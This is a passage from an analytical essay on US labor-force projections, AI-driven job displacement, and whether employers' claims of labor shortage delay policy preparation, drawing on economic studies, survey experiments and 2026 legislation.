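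2.1 / 170 ≈ 1.2 percent

over ten years, or about 0.12 percent a year. Hiring Lab's is 3.7 percent over seven years, or 0.54 percent a year.

The two projections seem to differ mainly because of their assumptions about retirement. Ruggles assumes that people of each age will be as likely to work as they were in 2024. Hiring Lab assumes that people aged 65 to 75 will retire in a wave between 2026 and 2032, as the last baby boomers qualify for full Social Security benefits, and that the wave will then subside. Hiring Lab also leaves out farm workers and the self-employed. Immigration does not explain the difference, because both projections hold net immigration at 410,000 people a year, its level in 2025.

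The two projections look further apart than they are because they cover different years. Ruggles expects the labor force to gain 9.1 million workers in the 2020s, and it had already gained about 8 million by 2025. If it gains another million by 2030 and then loses 2.1 million by 2040, it will be about a million smaller than in 2025. Hiring Lab expects a partial recovery after 2032 and puts the loss by 2040 at 1.2 million. The two disagree mainly about the early 2030s, when Hiring Lab expects a deep trough and Ruggles expects a slow decline to begin. Recent data give Hiring Lab some support, since the share of people aged 55 and over who are in the labor force fell by more than a percentage point in the year to the summer of 2026. But that age group is getting older, which lowers the share even if nobody retires earlier than before.

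Immigration policy could change the projected number of workers more than any assumption about retirement. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, notes that the Congressional Budget Office forecasts a decline in the US-born population aged 20 to 64 every year for the next decade. Past births largely determine that decline, but the government decides how many immigrants will offset it. Ruggles also ran a projection in which net immigration rises to 2.2 million a year by 2030 and 2.4 million by 2040. That adds 9.7 million workers during the 2030s, turning a loss of 2.1 million into a gain of 7.6 million.

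Both projections are about labor scarcity, but whether employers face a lasting shortage depends on what they pay. Ruggles expects wages to rise, which would draw more people into work and lead some to retire later, so the labor force would shrink less than the projection shows.

### Low birth rates, machines and pay

When workers become scarce, employers have more reason to buy machines that replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues have tested this on seven decades of data. Their main comparison relates the birth rate in 1950 to economic growth between 1970 and 2020 in 107 countries. They chose a birth rate from twenty years earlier because a boom in the 1990s, for example, can attract immigrants or help people live longer, but it cannot change how many babies were born in 1950. This makes the birth rate a cleaner measure of how many new workers arrive. They also held constant each country's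 income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older adults.

Output per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates. In the study's main table, a birth rate lower by one percentage point (one fewer birth a year for every 100 people) goes with about 26 percent more output per working-age adult by 2020, or a little under half a percentage point of extra growth a year. In 1950 the American birth rate was 1.6 points lower than Mexico's, which by this estimate explains about three-quarters of the gap in growth between the two countries over the next fifty years.

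The size of the effect is uncertain. When the economists also account for education, urbanization and world region, the 26 percent shrinks to about 4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Splitting the period in half, with the same adjustments, gives a more robust estimate of about 12 percent. The American evidence holds up better. Across 722 local labor markets, a birth rate one point lower in 1940 was associated with wages about 16 percent higher by 2020, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. With every adjustment included, the gain is still about 7 percent and clearly different from zero.

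Total output did not fall where births were low, even though fewer people were working. Suppose the working-age population is 16 percent smaller than it would have been, which is roughly what a one-point difference in the birth rate produces after fifty years. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income, so losing 16 percent of them should directly cost about

0.6 × 16 = 9.6 percent

of output. Something made up the loss. In the country data, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that go into it, rose by about 15 percent over thirty years, more than enough to do so. Capital also increased, whereas standard growth models predict that a country with fewer workers will invest less.

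Patent data suggest that machines are part of the reason. Countries with low birth rates produced a larger share of patents in computing and communications and in labor-intensive industries. Their share of automation patents also rose, but the estimate is statistically clear only in the first decade. These patents were filed in the United States, and they are better evidence of where companies invent things than of where employers use them. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary for general readers, says only that the gains are "perhaps" due to labor-saving inventions.

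Deaths in the Second World War provide a separate test, because military deaths removed mostly young men while civilian deaths removed people of all ages. Among 31 countries, those that lost an extra 1 percent of their prewar population as soldiers had incomes per person about 9 percent higher in 1985. Those that lost an extra 1 percent as civilians had incomes about 4 percent lower, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. This pattern is consistent with a lack of young workers leading employers to mechanize. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and many of the countries also went through occupation, communism or postwar aid.

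The study supports an important part of the shortage argument. Over the past seventy years, places that ran short of young workers adopted better technology, and average pay there did not suffer. But machines can still hurt workers when employers adopt them for other reasons. In a town with 100 workers and 100 jobs, if ten workers retire and employers buy machines that do ten jobs, 90 workers remain for 90 jobs. If nobody retires but employers buy the machines anyway because they have become cheap, there are 100 workers for 90 jobs until somebody creates ten more. Low birth rates produced something like the first case.

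AI looks more like the second. BIS's *AI and the global economy* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a large investment surge that companies increasingly finance with debt. A lack of workers is hardly the main reason for it. The response to scarcity in the past was also slow. The American birth rate fell from about 1.43 per 100 people in 2007 to about 1.07 in 2024. If the main estimate for countries applied, this would raise output per working-age adult by

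0.36 × 23 ≈ 8 percent

over fifty years, or less than 0.2 percent a year. (The 23 is the main estimate in logarithmic units, which suit small changes.) If AI raises productivity growth by a full percentage point or more, most of the increase will have come from the technology itself and not from the lack of workers.

Average pay can also hide losses among some workers. In the economists' model, the gains from automation go to owners of capital and to older, skilled workers rather than to young workers. The economists also warn that the populations of countries such as China will age and shrink faster than any in their data.

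### Young industries and old ones

Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds that AI mostly cannot do the jobs that older workers are leaving, where it would best relieve the scarcity of workers. AI and robots most readily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Farming and health care employ many people and have older workforces, but less of their work can be automated.

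Comparisons of individual workers give a similar result. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD paper, uses an international survey of adult skills to measure AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Overall exposure is highest in middle age, but exposure to automation, where AI would do the task instead of the worker, falls quickly with age.

Labor shortages and AI also affect groups with different levels of schooling. Econofact's *Immigration and Waning US Labor Force Growth* (2024) reports that the US-born population aged 18 to 65 has shrunk since 2020, most of all among people without a college education, and that unfilled jobs have increased in farming, construction and hospitality. AI is most useful in offices, where many workers have degrees.

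Hiring Lab modeled ten broad industries to estimate the consequences. In its pessimistic scenario, where AI mostly replaces people, the United States has 8.8 million fewer jobs in 2032 than in 2025. Hiring Lab attributes 6.4 million of the lost jobs to aging and low immigration and 2.4 million to AI. AI accounts for fewer of the losses, but a bookkeeper whose tasks it takes over still needs a job, whereas nobody is put out of work when a hospital cannot replace a retiring nurse.

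The projected unemployment figures show the difference. The labor force falls from 159.1 million to 153.2 million, while employment falls to about 142.2 million, so the unemployment rate in 2032 would be about

(153.2 − 142.2) / 153.2 ≈ 7.2 percent,

up from 4.5 percent in 2025. The increase is very uneven. Unemployment reaches 21 percent in information industries such as software and media, and about 11 or 12 percent in finance and in professional and business services. It stays below 5 percent in construction, retail, and education and health. If AI mainly helps people do their jobs, the model shows far smaller losses, but even then AI offsets only about 11 percent of the job losses from demographic change.

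These results depend heavily on how hard it is to change occupations. Among people who took nursing jobs, 68 percent came from another nursing job, and 72 percent of those who left a nursing job stayed in nursing. Licenses and training explain much of this, and so does pay. A laid-off programmer might train as a nurse if nurses earned what programmers used to earn. According to Hiring Lab, policy could reduce part of the mismatch, for instance by subsidizing training or wages in health care and retail. Its model also assumes a size for AI's effect, and if the effect is larger, the 2.4 million figure is much too low.

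A mismatch is easier to fix when it mainly affects young people than when it affects the middle-aged. A student of 19 can choose nursing school over accounting and then use the training for forty years. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) notes that older workers recover less easily from setbacks and that earlier waves of automation hurt them more. AI may displace fewer people over 50, but those it does displace will probably lose more. Location should be less of a problem for displaced clerical workers than it was for factory workers, because clerical jobs are spread across the country.

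### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on whether AI is already replacing young office workers comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who in 2025 analyzed records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations hardly changed.

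A Brookings review of the research calls the evidence inconclusive. It cites Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment rose less in occupations highly exposed to AI than elsewhere. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. They attribute the decline to rising interest rates. Morgan Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the timing.

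The finding about unemployment conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it doesn't assign an occupation to graduates who have never worked. If companies stop hiring junior analysts, the young people they would have hired are not counted as unemployed analysts, but payroll records do show the drop in hiring.

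The objection about timing is stronger. AI cannot have caused a decline that started before companies could use it. High interest rates would affect older workers too, but companies that need to save money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts the young most. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic. Interest rates and overhiring probably started the decline, and AI may have added to it. Early in 2026, fewer than one in five American companies used AI, so the data Brookings reviewed could not have shown its full effect.

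The mix of occupations shows no sudden break either. According to Brookings, it changed about as fast in the three years after ChatGPT's release as when offices adopted personal computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. It changed faster in the 1940s and 1950s, as people left farming, but employers then were adding jobs for people without degrees, and many displaced farm workers could start in a factory within days.

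The number of people forecast to have to change occupations is large but not unprecedented. In July 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated that 11.8 million Americans worked in occupations that would shrink by 2030 and might have to find different work, or about 1.5 million people a year. Almost twice as many changed occupations each year during the pandemic, from 2019 to 2022, but most of them moved because better jobs were available, and employers had record numbers of vacancies. A bookkeeper who has to leave when few offices are hiring will find the change much harder.

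### Computer science, once a scarce skill

Students who chose computer science in the 2010s followed forecasters' advice. Supporters of teaching programming in schools, including the Obama White House, warned that by 2020 the United States would have 1.4 million computing jobs but only 400,000 computer science graduates. Like the National Science Foundation's 1987 forecast, the comparison left out pay. It also ignored programmers who have degrees in other subjects or learned on the job.

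American colleges responded anyway, increasing the number of bachelor's degrees they awarded in computer and information sciences from about 43,000 in 2011 to more than 108,000 in 2022. Many of the new graduates looked for work as technology companies were cutting back. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for recent computer science graduates at 6.1 percent in 2023, about twice the rate for art history graduates.

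Students have noticed. According to National Student Clearinghouse data released in October 2026, undergraduate enrollment in these programs fell by more than 12 percent that fall and by 18 percent over two years. The decline is therefore speeding up, since the previous year's drop must have been

1 − 0.82 / 0.88 ≈ 7 percent.

Graduate programs lost 27 percent over the two years. Undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose slightly, so the students mostly went into other subjects.

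Journalists blame AI, which now writes much of the code that junior programmers used to write. Fewer entry-level jobs would have discouraged students whatever the cause, and the figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. They do show how quickly a supposedly scarce skill can become plentiful. A student who enrolled in 2021, when companies were competing for programmers, graduated in 2025 into one of the weakest job markets for them in years. If demand for people who can direct and check AI systems grows, employers will instead be short of graduates in 2030 because students avoided the subject in 2026.

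### Comparing lost jobs with lost workers

For the country as a whole, the automation commission's arithmetic of 1966 still applies. With hours unchanged, it comes to

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker.

If output grows by 2 percent a year and AI raises the growth of output per worker to 3.5 percent, the number of jobs falls by about 1.5 percent a year. The workforce would shrink by 0.12 percent a year in Ruggles's projection and 0.54 percent in Hiring Lab's. Jobs would disappear about twelve times as fast as workers in Ruggles's projection and about three times as fast in Hiring Lab's.

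The result is very different if productivity grows a little more slowly. The table starts with a labor force of 170 million, of whom 163 million are at work, close to the American figures in 2026. It shows the unemployment rate after seven years if output grows by 2 percent a year.

| Growth of output per worker | Workforce shrinks 0.12% a year | Workforce shrinks 0.54% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% a year | 3.3% | 0.4% |
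| 2.5% a year | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| 3.5% a year | 12.7% | 10.1% |

An unemployment rate of 0.4 percent is impossible in practice because some people are always between jobs. Employers would face a severe shortage, and claims that the country needs AI to replace missing workers would be correct. But in both projections, an extra one and a half points of productivity growth turns a tight labor market into mass unemployment, and the smaller workforce lowers the unemployment rate by only two or three points. If output grows by 2 percent a year, unemployment does not rise as long as productivity grows by no more than about 2.1 percent a year in Ruggles's projection, or a little over 2.5 percent in Hiring Lab's.

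The weakest assumption is that output would keep growing by only 2 percent. Productivity grew quickly in the two decades after the Second World War, but output usually grew even faster, and unemployment was mostly low. The combination in the bottom row of the table did occur from 2001 to 2003, however, when output grew by an average of about 1.8 percent a year, output per hour grew by more than 3 percent, and employers cut about 2.7 million jobs. Competition from imports caused some of those losses, and employment recovered once demand did.

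The Federal Reserve could respond to high unemployment by cutting interest rates to raise demand, much as Walter Heller's council wanted to raise it with a tax cut in 1963. But the Bank for International Settlements notes that AI affects demand and supply at the same time, which makes it harder for central banks to tell whether demand is too high or too low relative to supply. It also considers the size of AI's productivity gain uncertain.

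Working hours could also fall. If output per worker rose by 3.5 percent a year and everyone worked somewhat less, the same output would need more people. To keep employment in step with Ruggles's workforce, the average week would have to shorten by about 1.3 percent a year, from about 34 hours to about 30 within ten years. That is nearly twice as fast as in the first half of the twentieth century, when the workweek shortened by about 0.7 percent a year. Many people would also earn less per week unless their hourly pay rose to match, as unions demanded when they asked for a 30-hour week.

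The numbers of jobs and workers can balance nationally even while many people lose their jobs. Information, finance, and professional and business services together employ about 35 million Americans. If AI raised productivity there by 5 percent a year while demand for their work grew by 2 percent, these industries would lose about a million jobs a year. If output in health care, which has about 23 million workers, grew by 3 percent a year and productivity by 1 percent, health care would add about 450,000 jobs a year. The net loss of some 550,000 jobs a year falls between two estimates of the annual decline in the workforce, Ruggles's of about 210,000 and Hiring Lab's of about 840,000. The unemployment rate might therefore hardly move, and an official who looked only at that rate would see no need to act.

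Retirements would not fully absorb those losses. A million jobs is 2.9 percent of the total in these industries, and Hiring Lab expects retirement rates above 3 percent mainly in education and health, manufacturing and government, where workers are older. Office industries could therefore hire almost no new graduates in such years, and some would have to lay people off.

On average, economists expect less drastic change than this, but they are very unsure. *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, an article in the human resources magazine HCAMag, reports on a March 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that surveyed nearly 200 economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters. The median economist expected output to grow by 2.5 percent a year, unemployment to stay near 5 percent, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent to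 58.3 percent by 2050, partly because the population is aging. They expected clerical jobs to shrink the most and personal care and health jobs to grow.

The economists were also asked to suppose that by 2030 AI would outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, which the median economist thought had a 14 percent chance of happening. In that case they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attributed about half of that fall to AI, or

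(62.6 − 55) / 2 = 3.8 points,

which is about 10 million people. The most pessimistic tenth of economists expected the share to be 45.5 percent or less. They gave these answers before most of 2026's advances in AI.

Any of these people who stopped looking for work would not be counted as unemployed, as happened with many poorly educated men in the 1960s, and the country would appear to be short of workers. Ruggles's projection is a useful baseline because it holds constant the share of people at each age who are working or looking for work. If the labor force shrinks faster than projected, and that share falls among people aged 25 to 54, who are too young to retire, aging does not explain the faster decline.

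## Whether talk of shortage delays preparation for AI job losses

The delay hypothesis is that when lawmakers, unions and workers hear that machines fill vacancies, many of them put off measures they would take if they expected layoffs. For example, an official who sees a shrinking labor force and low unemployment may decide that the country needs more workers and that help for people who lose jobs to AI can wait.

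Talk of a labor shortage delays preparation for AI job losses only if people believe it and therefore expect fewer layoffs. Expecting fewer layoffs must then weaken their support for a safeguard, such as retraining or severance pay. The safeguard must also have had a real chance of being adopted otherwise.

The hypothesis that talk of shortage delays preparation would look weak if lawmakers often adopted safeguards while employers were complaining of shortages, or if those who rejected safeguards gave reasons other than shortage. It would also look weak if people who read a reassuring account of automation wanted as much help for displaced workers as people who read an alarming one.

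### Nine shortage claims and what followed

The table pairs nine claims of labor shortage in the United States and Japan with later decisions about workers whom machines or other changes might displace. The unemployment rates are annual averages for the year of each decision.

| Shortage claim | Unemployment | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955: too few workers for the next decade | 4.4% (1955) | Congressional subcommittee called for no broad legislation | Prosperity |
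| 1962: skilled jobs going unfilled | 5.5% (1962) | Congress created a retraining program | Recessions and long-term unemployment |
| 1960s: too few farm workers | 7.1% (1977) | California legislature dropped reports on the social effects of farm research | University lobbying |
| 1966: skill shortages | 3.8% (1966) | Labor Department's training goals gave displaced workers no share of their own | The boom and the fight against poverty |
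| 1980: small Japanese factories short of workers | 2.6% (1983) | Nissan promised no layoffs because of new technology | Union bargaining as robots spread |
| 1987: too few skilled workers by 2000 | 5.5% (1988) | Congress expanded aid and required notice of mass layoffs | Plant closings, and the forecast itself |
| 2011: the "skills gap" | 6.2% (2014) | Congress let local boards move displaced workers' money to other adults | Demand for local flexibility |
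| 2021: record vacancies | 3.6% (2022) | Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse | A dispute over trade agreements |
| 2021: too few truck drivers | 3.6% (2023) | California's governor vetoed a bill requiring a person in driverless trucks | Governor's view that a state agency could regulate them |

Three of the nine decisions gave workers more protection, so a shortage claim does not always prevent such protection. In 1962 and 1988, the claim was even part of the argument for helping workers.

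In the other six cases, the people responsible rarely gave a shortage as their reason. The 2014 law comes closest to fitting the hypothesis, because it required states to plan training around jobs in demand and also loosened the rule that reserved money for displaced workers. The farm case mostly shows that tomato pickers had little political power.

Claims of shortage had a clearer effect on who received the money. Congress began paying for science students in 1958, four years before it paid to retrain workers replaced by machines. In 1966 the Labor Department reserved a share of training for occupations short of workers and the rest for disadvantaged people. A laid-off machinist could therefore lose out even if no legislator voted against aid for machinists.

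Talk of labor shortage seems to have reassured unions the least. New York's nurses went on strike for limits on AI, among other things, while hospitals were describing AI as relief for a nurse shortage. Students were more easily misled, as in the rush into computer science in the 2010s.

### Low unemployment as the common cause

The main rival explanation is that low unemployment causes both the talk of shortage and the lack of preparation. Employers complain most about hiring when few people are out of work, which is also when voters worry least about layoffs. The two would therefore coincide even if employers' complaints had no influence on legislators.

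The American rows of the table fit this fairly well. Displaced workers lost something or gained nothing in all four decisions made with unemployment below 4.5 percent, and gained in two of the four made with unemployment above 5 percent. But eight cases are very few, and every row starts with a shortage claim, so the table cannot show what would have happened without one. By comparison, the West Coast dockworkers gave up their wage guarantee in 1966 because work was plentiful, not because anyone had persuaded them that the ports were short of men.

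The Economic Policy Institute cites the late 1990s as evidence that alarm about technology depends more on the job market than on the technology itself. Its researchers found waves of alarm in the early 1980s, the early 2000s and the 2010s, but none in the second half of the 1990s, when the internet arrived and productivity growth sped up. They attribute the calm to unemployment low enough to raise most workers' pay. This is good evidence that a strong job market reduces fear of technology. But it doesn't show whether low unemployment or talk of shortage had that effect, because employers were also claiming a shortage of programmers in those years, and Congress raised the limit on skilled visas twice.

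Cases in which employers reported shortages while many people were out of work help separate the two explanations. In 1962 Congress responded by creating a retraining program, which favors the rival explanation, based on unemployment. In 2014 it responded by weakening the protection of funds for displaced workers, which favors the delay hypothesis. Unemployment seems to better explain whether Congress acts, while claims of shortage seem to better explain what it funds.

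A delay in preparing can do harm whether or not talk of shortage causes it. More than three years passed between the elections of 1958 and the training law of 1962, and in its first year the program reached fewer than one in a hundred unemployed people. If AI eliminates office jobs quickly, a program that Congress starts after the layoffs will come too late for most of the people who need it.

### Experiments on how people hear about automation

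Survey experiments can remove the influence of the job market because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. No published experiment appears to have tested the exact claim that machines fill vacancies, but two tested similar reassurances.

For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 employed or job-seeking people in the United States and Germany in early 2019. They told one group that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, and cited a study of many countries that found no net loss of jobs from robots. This lowered people's worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small change. People who were already hopeful about technology then wanted less government action, while those with neutral views wanted slightly more and pessimists did not change their views. Overall, the message had no clear effect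 on support for government action.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a larger experiment with fictitious political speeches. In the fall of 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Of those who read no speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A speech promising new jobs and higher productivity lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, a speech predicting fewer jobs raised it by 6.7 points, and a speech mentioning both possibilities raised it by 4 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the differences had disappeared.

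That is the best evidence for the delay hypothesis, but the effect is weak. The hopeful speech also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. But politicians repeat their claims, and employers have repeated the shortage argument for decades. An experiment with a single short text cannot measure the effect of that repetition.

Other researchers tested warnings and mostly found that alarm does not turn into support for policy:

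- Colombe Ladreit gave 2,977 Americans an article about a food company laying off 20 percent of its staff. Some versions said that machines would replace the workers, and others gave no cause. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that blaming machines did not raise support for retraining, financial aid, or taxes on firms. Readers worried more about American jobs in general but not about their own, and more of them thought the company was justified.
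- Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the warnings together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation.
- Zhang had earlier run three studies with similar results, described by the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their opposition to immigration and trade even after learning that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

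These results do not rule out an effect as small as the one from the hopeful speech. Ladreit designed the study to detect a change of 0.13 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on which 64 percent say yes, a change of 2.6 points is only

0.026 / √(0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

How people explain job losses seems to matter more than the warning itself. In a British experiment, Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* found that people who learned they were vulnerable to automation wanted no more redistribution than before, and in some cases less. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work* reports that their support for several redistributive policies rose when they also read that the rich were gaining at workers' expense. The shortage argument may therefore work partly by making automation seem fair, because no one is wronged when a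 machine takes a job nobody wanted.

By contrast, an experiment by the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found that fear of automation does lead workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, according to a summary in Naked Capitalism, *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023). Frightened workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. A worker who believes that machines only fill vacancies would then have less reason to join a union.

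### What employers do with the same information

Managers appear to react to talk of displacement more strongly than voters do. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers planned to adopt less AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The pessimistic speech moved voters' demand for intervention by only about 0.14 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ. If managers hold back because they dislike replacing people, telling them that AI only fills empty jobs could also bring job losses sooner by removing that reluctance, though nobody has tested this.

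Reluctant managers may give way to competition in any case. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model in which every firm can see exactly what automation will do and automates too much anyway. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost wage from other sources and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses

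0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

in sales. With ten equal competitors, the firm that automates bears only a tenth of that, or $3.50. It compares a saving of $70 with a loss of $3.50, while the industry as a whole should compare $70 with $35. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, the firms go

(70 − 3.50) / (70 − 35) = 1.9

times as far as would be best for their own combined profits.

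The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their gains on the industry's products and that wages stay fixed, though the result holds when the economists relax both assumptions. It also assumes that nothing else restores the lost demand, but the Federal Reserve would at least try to. If the model is roughly right, honest forecasts alone will not restrain employers, and will help only if governments and unions act on them. The remedy in the model is a tax on each automated task. Retraining only reduces the problem, and a basic income does not change the firm's reason to automate.

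### What lawmakers propose

Votes and speeches are better evidence about lawmakers than surveys of the public. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317, or 0.35 percent, connected AI to work. A language model classified the speeches, and its judgments of relevance matched a human coder's 97.8 percent of the time.

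Of the responses lawmakers proposed, 55.2 percent were for promoting and investing in AI, 21.8 percent for regulating or restricting it, and 20.6 percent for training. Compensation, such as unemployment benefits, shorter hours and a basic income, made up 2.3 percent.

The partisan pattern partly fits the delay hypothesis. Lawmakers who described AI as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to promote it, and parties in government were more hopeful than parties in opposition. But lawmakers who described AI as a threat to workers mostly proposed regulation, not compensation. Even the radical left, which treated AI as a threat in about nine of ten speeches that took a clear view, rarely asked for income support. Expecting job losses is evidently not enough to make legislators plan support for people who lose their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose out may not yet be a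 large enough group to organize around. Their categories combine shortage arguments with hopeful claims about productivity and competitiveness, so the figures cannot show how much the shortage argument contributed.

### American bills and plans in late 2026

In May 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman 2026) reported that economists disagreed about whether AI would cause widespread job losses but agreed that the federal safety net was not ready for them. Several bills followed, but none had become law by early December.

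On October 23 Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set minimum federal standards for unemployment insurance and cover more kinds of workers. People could collect benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Most states now pay for up to 26 weeks.

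The national unemployment rate has reached that 8.5 percent threshold in only four downturns since the Second World War. It would stay below 8.5 percent in 2032 even in Indeed's pessimistic forecast, in which workers in information industries fare far worse than average. A laid-off programmer in a place with average unemployment would not qualify for the full 52 weeks.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, also a Democrat, proposed taxing large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements from former officials, the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and others, who cite disruption and displacement as reasons for the bill. Wyden also cited fear of AI job losses. Supporters of these bills have not adopted the shortage argument.

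Other bills would collect information on job losses from AI. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that large companies and federal agencies report every quarter on layoffs caused by AI. The reports would also include positions left unfilled because of AI, so they would cover jobs lost through attrition. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bipartisan effort to improve the statistics.

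States have gone further. Giella (2026) reported on December 3, in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that three of them make companies disclose AI's part in layoffs. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2026 requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. The bill's sponsors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

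Disclosure depends on employers' honesty. In March 2025 New York added a box to its layoff notices for companies to check if automation was a reason. None of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices by early 2026 had checked it. Yet companies do cite AI elsewhere. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find work, counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These were 21 percent of all the cuts it counted. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people a month, so the AI cuts amount to less than 1 percent of all layoffs and dismissals. Some companies may also blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales.

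The Trump administration has made the shortage argument but has not entirely ignored displacement. In its AI Action Plan, it told the Labor Department to use available money for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI, and called for a research hub to study AI's effects on work. But the plan provided no new money for these measures, and the administration's 2026 budget request would have merged most federal training programs into a single grant and cut their total funding by about $1.6 billion.

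Among opponents of new programs, scholars at the Cato Institute come closest to confirming that talk of shortage delays preparation. They cited a shortage of talent while warning against hurried intervention, but they would probably have opposed the programs anyway. Congress has simpler reasons for inaction, including economists' uncertainty and a Democratic minority that could not pass its own bills.

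### How AI-exposed workers fare after retraining

In 2025, Benjamin Hyman and three colleagues carried out the largest study of retraining for workers in AI-exposed jobs. They examined more than 1.6 million periods of training in the main federal program between 2012 and 2023, and compared the trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help.

Workers from exposed occupations gained from training, but about 25 percent less than workers from occupations with little exposure. Among exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who took more general courses. For every $100 gained by a worker with little exposure, an exposed worker gained about $75, and one who trained for AI-intensive work gained a little over $50. So learning AI skills, as workers are commonly advised to do, was not the best choice for the typical trainee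 in those years.

People who choose training may differ from people who only ask for job-search help, so the gains could be overestimated. The data also end in 2023, before AI could do much of what it does now. Most importantly, the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were competing for workers. Retraining seems to work best when employers are short of staff, which is when lawmakers see the least need for it. In a slump caused by AI, the same courses would probably help less.

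The workers who most need help are a minority of those exposed to AI. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, counted 37.1 million Americans in highly exposed jobs and judged that 26.5 million held jobs whose workers could generally manage a change of work. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, have little capacity to adapt because of small savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local jobs. Women make up 86 percent of this group. The federal program's total enrollment over twelve years would cover only about a quarter of the 6.1 million.

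### The case for waiting

People who predicted mass displacement have been wrong at least as often as people who predicted shortages. The Technocrats of 1932 mistook the Depression for the end of work, and the 1964 memorandum on cybernation predicted mass displacement at the start of a long boom. A government that had rebuilt its welfare system around either forecast would have wasted money and perhaps discouraged people from working. Research so far on AI's effects is mixed, and Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) favors targeted policies that can change with the evidence rather than sweeping intervention.

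The Economic Policy Institute objects to AI-specific policy for a different reason. It describes technology as an "alibi" for decisions that weakened workers, such as letting unemployment stay high, leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods, and failing to protect unions. In the mid-2010s, for example, employers used software to reject applicants who had been out of work for six months, and some people wanted to ban the practice. The institute argues that there were too few jobs, so a ban would only have changed which unemployed people were hired, while more spending in the economy would have helped all of them.

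The institute reverses the delay hypothesis by arguing that talk of displacement distracts lawmakers from what would help. The institute's record on past technologies is strong, and it supports bargaining over AI in individual workplaces. But the institute's remedy depends on the government's ability to keep unemployment low, which is harder if AI raises productivity much faster than demand grows. The institute concedes that AI could be the exception, though it sees no evidence of that yet.

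Claims of shortage have also helped win federal money for science education after Sputnik and for community college courses after the 2008 recession. Republicans who would reject a program for workers who lose their jobs to AI might vote for one that trains electricians, and a displaced clerk could enroll in it if the rules allowed. But program managers may choose the applicants who are easiest to place in jobs.

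### Measures that help in either case

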